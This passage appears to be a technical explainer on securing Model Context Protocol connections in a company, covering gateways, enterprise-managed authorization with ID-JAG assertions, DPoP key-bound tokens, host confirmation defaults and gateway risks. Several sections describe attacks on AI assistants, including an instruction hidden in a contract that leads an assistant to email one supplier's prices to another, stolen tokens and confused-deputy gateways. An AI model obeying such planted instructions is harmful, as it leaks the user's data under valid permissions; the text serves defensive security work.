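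The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because a gateway that skips the check has the shared-account problem. Kumar and colleagues run the check before attaching the service account's credential, and they log both identities.

Their nightly programs log in with a service account's password through OAuth's password grant, which the OAuth 2.1 draft omits. A new gateway could use signed requests or client credentials, the standard OAuth method for programs.

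For human users, the gateway keeps the access token and gives the client an opaque session handle. The token never reaches Ana's laptop, and the gateway can renew it without asking her to log in again. But the handle is in effect a bearer token for the gateway. Anyone who copies it can make the calls Ana's role permits until the handle expires or the company cancels it.

### One login for many servers

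The other approach leaves clients connected directly to MCP servers but moves consent to the company's identity provider, the login system for all its applications. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes this as an optional extension that both the client and the server must support.

The extension is most useful for servers run by other companies. Suppose Ana uses the web version of her assistant, and her storage provider launches an MCP server with its own authorization server at `https://auth.storage.example.net`.

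1. An administrator sets a rule in the company's identity provider that lets the legal department reach the storage server through this assistant.
2. Ana logs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The assistant keeps the ID token, a signed statement of who logged in.
3. When the storage server requires this kind of login, the assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for an assertion addressed to the storage provider's authorization server.
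4. The identity provider checks Ana's groups and roles against the rule, and returns the assertion or an error.
5. The assistant logs in to the storage provider's authorization server as itself and presents the assertion.
6. That server checks the assertion and issues an ordinary access token. Ana sees no consent page.

Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the documentation for the Python library, describes the assertion as a statement that this user may reach this server through this client. Its technical name is an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, and its contents for Ana might be:

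```
{
  "jti": "9e43f81b",
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "https://auth.storage.example.net",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "resource": "https://storage.example.net/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The audience is the authorization server, `resource` is the MCP server that the assistant wants to use, and `jti` uniquely identifies the assertion. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) requires all these fields except `resource` and `scope`. The authorization server must confirm that the audience is its own issuer and that `client_id` matches the client presenting the assertion. Somebody who steals the assertion therefore also needs the client's credentials to redeem it.

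The identity provider may grant fewer scopes than the assistant requested, and the storage provider's authorization server may reduce them again or refuse the request. An `act` field can name an agent acting for the user, but the draft doesn't define how to validate it.

The extension also limits some attacks that use fake authorization servers. The identity provider issues assertions only for approved authorization servers, so it would refuse a request for `login.attacker.example`. The client still has to validate metadata files, as the flaw in the Python library showed, or it could send the assertion to an attacker.

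#### How fast access ends

Model Context Protocol describes revocation at the identity provider as immediate for all clients. That is true of new assertions, but the storage provider issues the access token, and it can remain valid after the identity provider has disabled Ana's account. In the draft's sample responses, an assertion lasts 300 seconds and an access token 86,400. With those values, an assistant that had just received an assertion could keep access for slightly over a day:

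300 + 86,400 = 86,700 seconds

A company that needs to remove access faster can ask its providers for shorter-lived access tokens or a way to cancel them. The draft discourages refresh tokens in this procedure, so the assistant has to return to the identity provider once its token and assertion have both expired. A gateway can refuse Ana's next call because every call passes through it.

#### Status and support

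The extension became stable in June 2026. At launch, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, Okta was the first identity provider to support it. The first clients were Claude, Claude Code, Cowork and Visual Studio Code, and the first servers came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack later joined on the Claude side.

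The underlying standard is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the May version was due to expire on 22 November 2026 unless renewed. The procedure works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all implement it the same way, so a Model Context Protocol interest group collects reports of incompatibilities.

Parecki and colleagues recommend it only for clients that can keep a credential secret. Ana's desktop assistant can't, so under the draft she would go through the ordinary consent page. Her company could give each laptop its own credential, but would then have to manage them all.

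### Tokens that work only with a key

A gateway and a central login both still depend on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* ties a token to a cryptographic key. Ana's assistant generates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it redeems its authorization code, it signs a short proof with that key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. Each later request includes a fresh proof, such as:

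```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://docs.example.com/mcp",
  "ath": "HASH_OF_THE_ACCESS_TOKEN",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "jti": "c41d7a"
}
```

The document server verifies the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token, and checks the method, address, time and token hash. This also works for desktop programs and can protect their refresh tokens.

| What the attacker has | Does the key stop the attack? |
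|---|---|
| A token copied from a log or a database | Yes, because the attacker can't sign a proof |
| A token and a fresh proof, intercepted together | Partly, because the proof works at one address for a short time |
| A program running on Ana's laptop | No, if the program can use the assistant's key |
| A client that Ana approved by mistake | No, because the token is tied to the attacker's own key |
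| An instruction hidden in a contract | No, because Ana's assistant signs the request itself |

The partial protection in the second row is weaker for MCP than for many web services. A proof covers the method and address but not the body, and every MCP tool call is a POST to the same address. An attacker who intercepted a proof for reading a file could attach it to a request to delete a file. The document server can prevent reuse by storing each `jti` value until the proof expires.

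DPoP also doesn't identify the client program. The malicious utility on Ana's laptop that copied her assistant's public client ID could generate its own key, and if she approved the login, it would receive a working token tied to that key.

### What hosts and development kits check by default

A company without a gateway relies on whatever checks its hosts and servers already make. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software development kits for building agents. Seven applications, including Visual Studio Code and Gemini CLI, asked the user before an ordinary MCP tool call. Another 32 hosts, including all the development kits, had no approval step by default, though seven of the kits, including those from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had one that could be turned on.

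Some applications had checks that missed dangerous calls. Cherry Studio, for example, asked for confirmation only for certain tools on its own file server, so a delete call to a server the user had added ran without confirmation.

The document server could ask for confirmation itself by sending the host a question to display, which MCP calls elicitation. However, only 6 of the 32 hosts without an approval step showed such questions by default. If the server author and the host maker each leave confirmation to the other, the product can delete files without asking anyone.

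Authorization for each tool has a similar gap. A kit can verify a token's signature and expiry, but it can't enforce a rule that `delete_document` requires `files:delete` unless the developer declares it. Huang and colleagues counted 1,279 open-source servers with no authorization check, which suggests that developers often leave such requirements out.

Conformance tests are only a partial remedy. According to *MCPGuard* (2026), MCP's official tests run clients and servers through set scenarios and check their observable behaviour, but not how a kit represents the protocol's rules internally. A kit could therefore pass and still accept messages that break the specification.

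### Guidance from outside the protocol

The software security foundation OWASP publishes a list of ten major MCP risks. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) sorts them by the layer of a system that can reduce each one, and tests the result on a company's file transfer server. Checks for expired tokens worked reliably, as did minimum scopes, which the file transfer software assigned before the OAuth login began. But the team still ran into limits at the protocol layer, despite using a memory-safe programming language and following strict security rules. A company that treats the OWASP list as a checklist for server developers will therefore leave some risks uncovered.

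Kumar and colleagues also draw on zero trust, which the US standards agency NIST described in SP 800-207 (2020). Zero trust doesn't grant a request access based on its network location. Their company is moving the gateway behind private tunnels so that it needs no public address, and the gateway still validates a token on every request inside the tunnel. An attacker who got into the tunnel, perhaps through server-side request forgery, would still need a valid token.

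### Arguments against centralising

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) offers some evidence that a shared login layer helps. No server hosted by Smithery, a platform that puts one login in front of every server, allowed anonymous access, compared with 35 percent of servers hosted elsewhere. The study attributes the difference to the platform's defaults. The sample was probably small, since the 35 percent appears to represent only seven servers. A server that requires a login may also still fail to limit what each user can do.

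#### One place to steal every token

An attacker who takes over a gateway may gain access to every server behind it. Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners* (2026) lists a high-severity flaw, CVE-2026-55887, in versions 0.21.0 to 0.42.1 of Docker's MCP gateway. The gateway starts servers from packages called container images, and an attacker could use a malicious label on an image to run code on the host machine.

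The usual alternative to a gateway also leaves many tokens to steal. Help Net Security describes teams that copy model keys and MCP credentials into each agent's configuration on every laptop and build machine. A gateway replaces those copies with one store that specialists can protect and monitor.

The company can also keep less in the store by having the gateway exchange tokens on demand. If each token lasts a minute, any in a stolen copy of the gateway's database will soon expire. An intruder who controls the running gateway could still request new tokens until the identity provider disabled the gateway's client. Third-party APIs that accept only static keys don't support token exchange, so the gateway has to store those keys, which should have the narrowest permissions available.

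#### The gateway as a confused deputy

A gateway acts for all its users, so it can easily apply one person's authority to another's request. In Tuskira's gateway, a profile determines which tools a caller may use. If an administrator hasn't attached a profile to a key, the caller chooses one in a request header. Someone who steals such a key from a build machine could request the finance department's profile. Attaching each key to one profile prevents this. As with handles, the gateway should take identity and permissions only from the verified credential.

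Data can leak even when every identity is correct. Suppose Ana's assistant may read contracts and email suppliers. If a hidden instruction makes it email one supplier's prices to another, both calls pass the gateway's permission checks. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that permissions for individual calls can't catch sensitive text sent as an ordinary argument to an approved destination.

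A gateway handles calls to several servers, so it could block outgoing mail after the assistant has read an outside document, or stop an agent that has opened 4,000 files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes limiting the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

#### What Ana no longer sees

Under enterprise-managed authorization, Ana doesn't approve individual servers and may not know which ones her assistant can use. If the assistant needs step-up authorization for `files:delete`, the client must not send her to the server's consent page, so the administrator's rule determines whether the assistant gets it. One overly broad rule could give a whole department's assistants deletion rights without any of its members noticing.

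However, many users never read the consent pages. If Ana's work tools never ask for consent, an unexpected consent page from an attacker's client will look suspicious. Removing the pages also keeps employees from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

Users can regain some oversight if the company shows them their connected servers and recent actions, and asks for approval only when the consequences are serious. The identity provider can also require a fresh login before it issues an assertion. *Approve What, Exactly?* has users approve risky calls with a passkey, a login key stored on their device, on a web page that the gateway controls. The page never changes a request while displaying it, so an attacker can't swap the details just before the user approves it.

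#### Connections outside the gateway

A gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. Ana can add a server to her assistant's settings, and a local stdio server may do all its work on her laptop without touching the company network. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector that looks for unapproved agents by reading the configuration files in a user's profile. The detector misses servers declared in a project's own files, such as `.mcp.json`, which many clients also read. A developer could therefore start using an unlisted server by opening somebody else's project.

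The most effective defense against connections that bypass the gateway is to have the storage provider accept only tokens arranged by the company's gateway or identity provider, and to stop employees from creating their own API keys. An unlisted server then can't reach the contracts with a login of its own. It could still read copies on the laptop, so sandboxing and restrictions in the host's settings are also needed. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues for controls beyond the gateway, covering how tools run, the systems that manage them, outgoing connections, and whether tools and data keep their intended meaning.

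Kumar and colleagues gave all employees one web connector and one desktop connector, which reach every approved server after a single company login. Employees have less reason to bypass a gateway that is quicker to use than the alternative.
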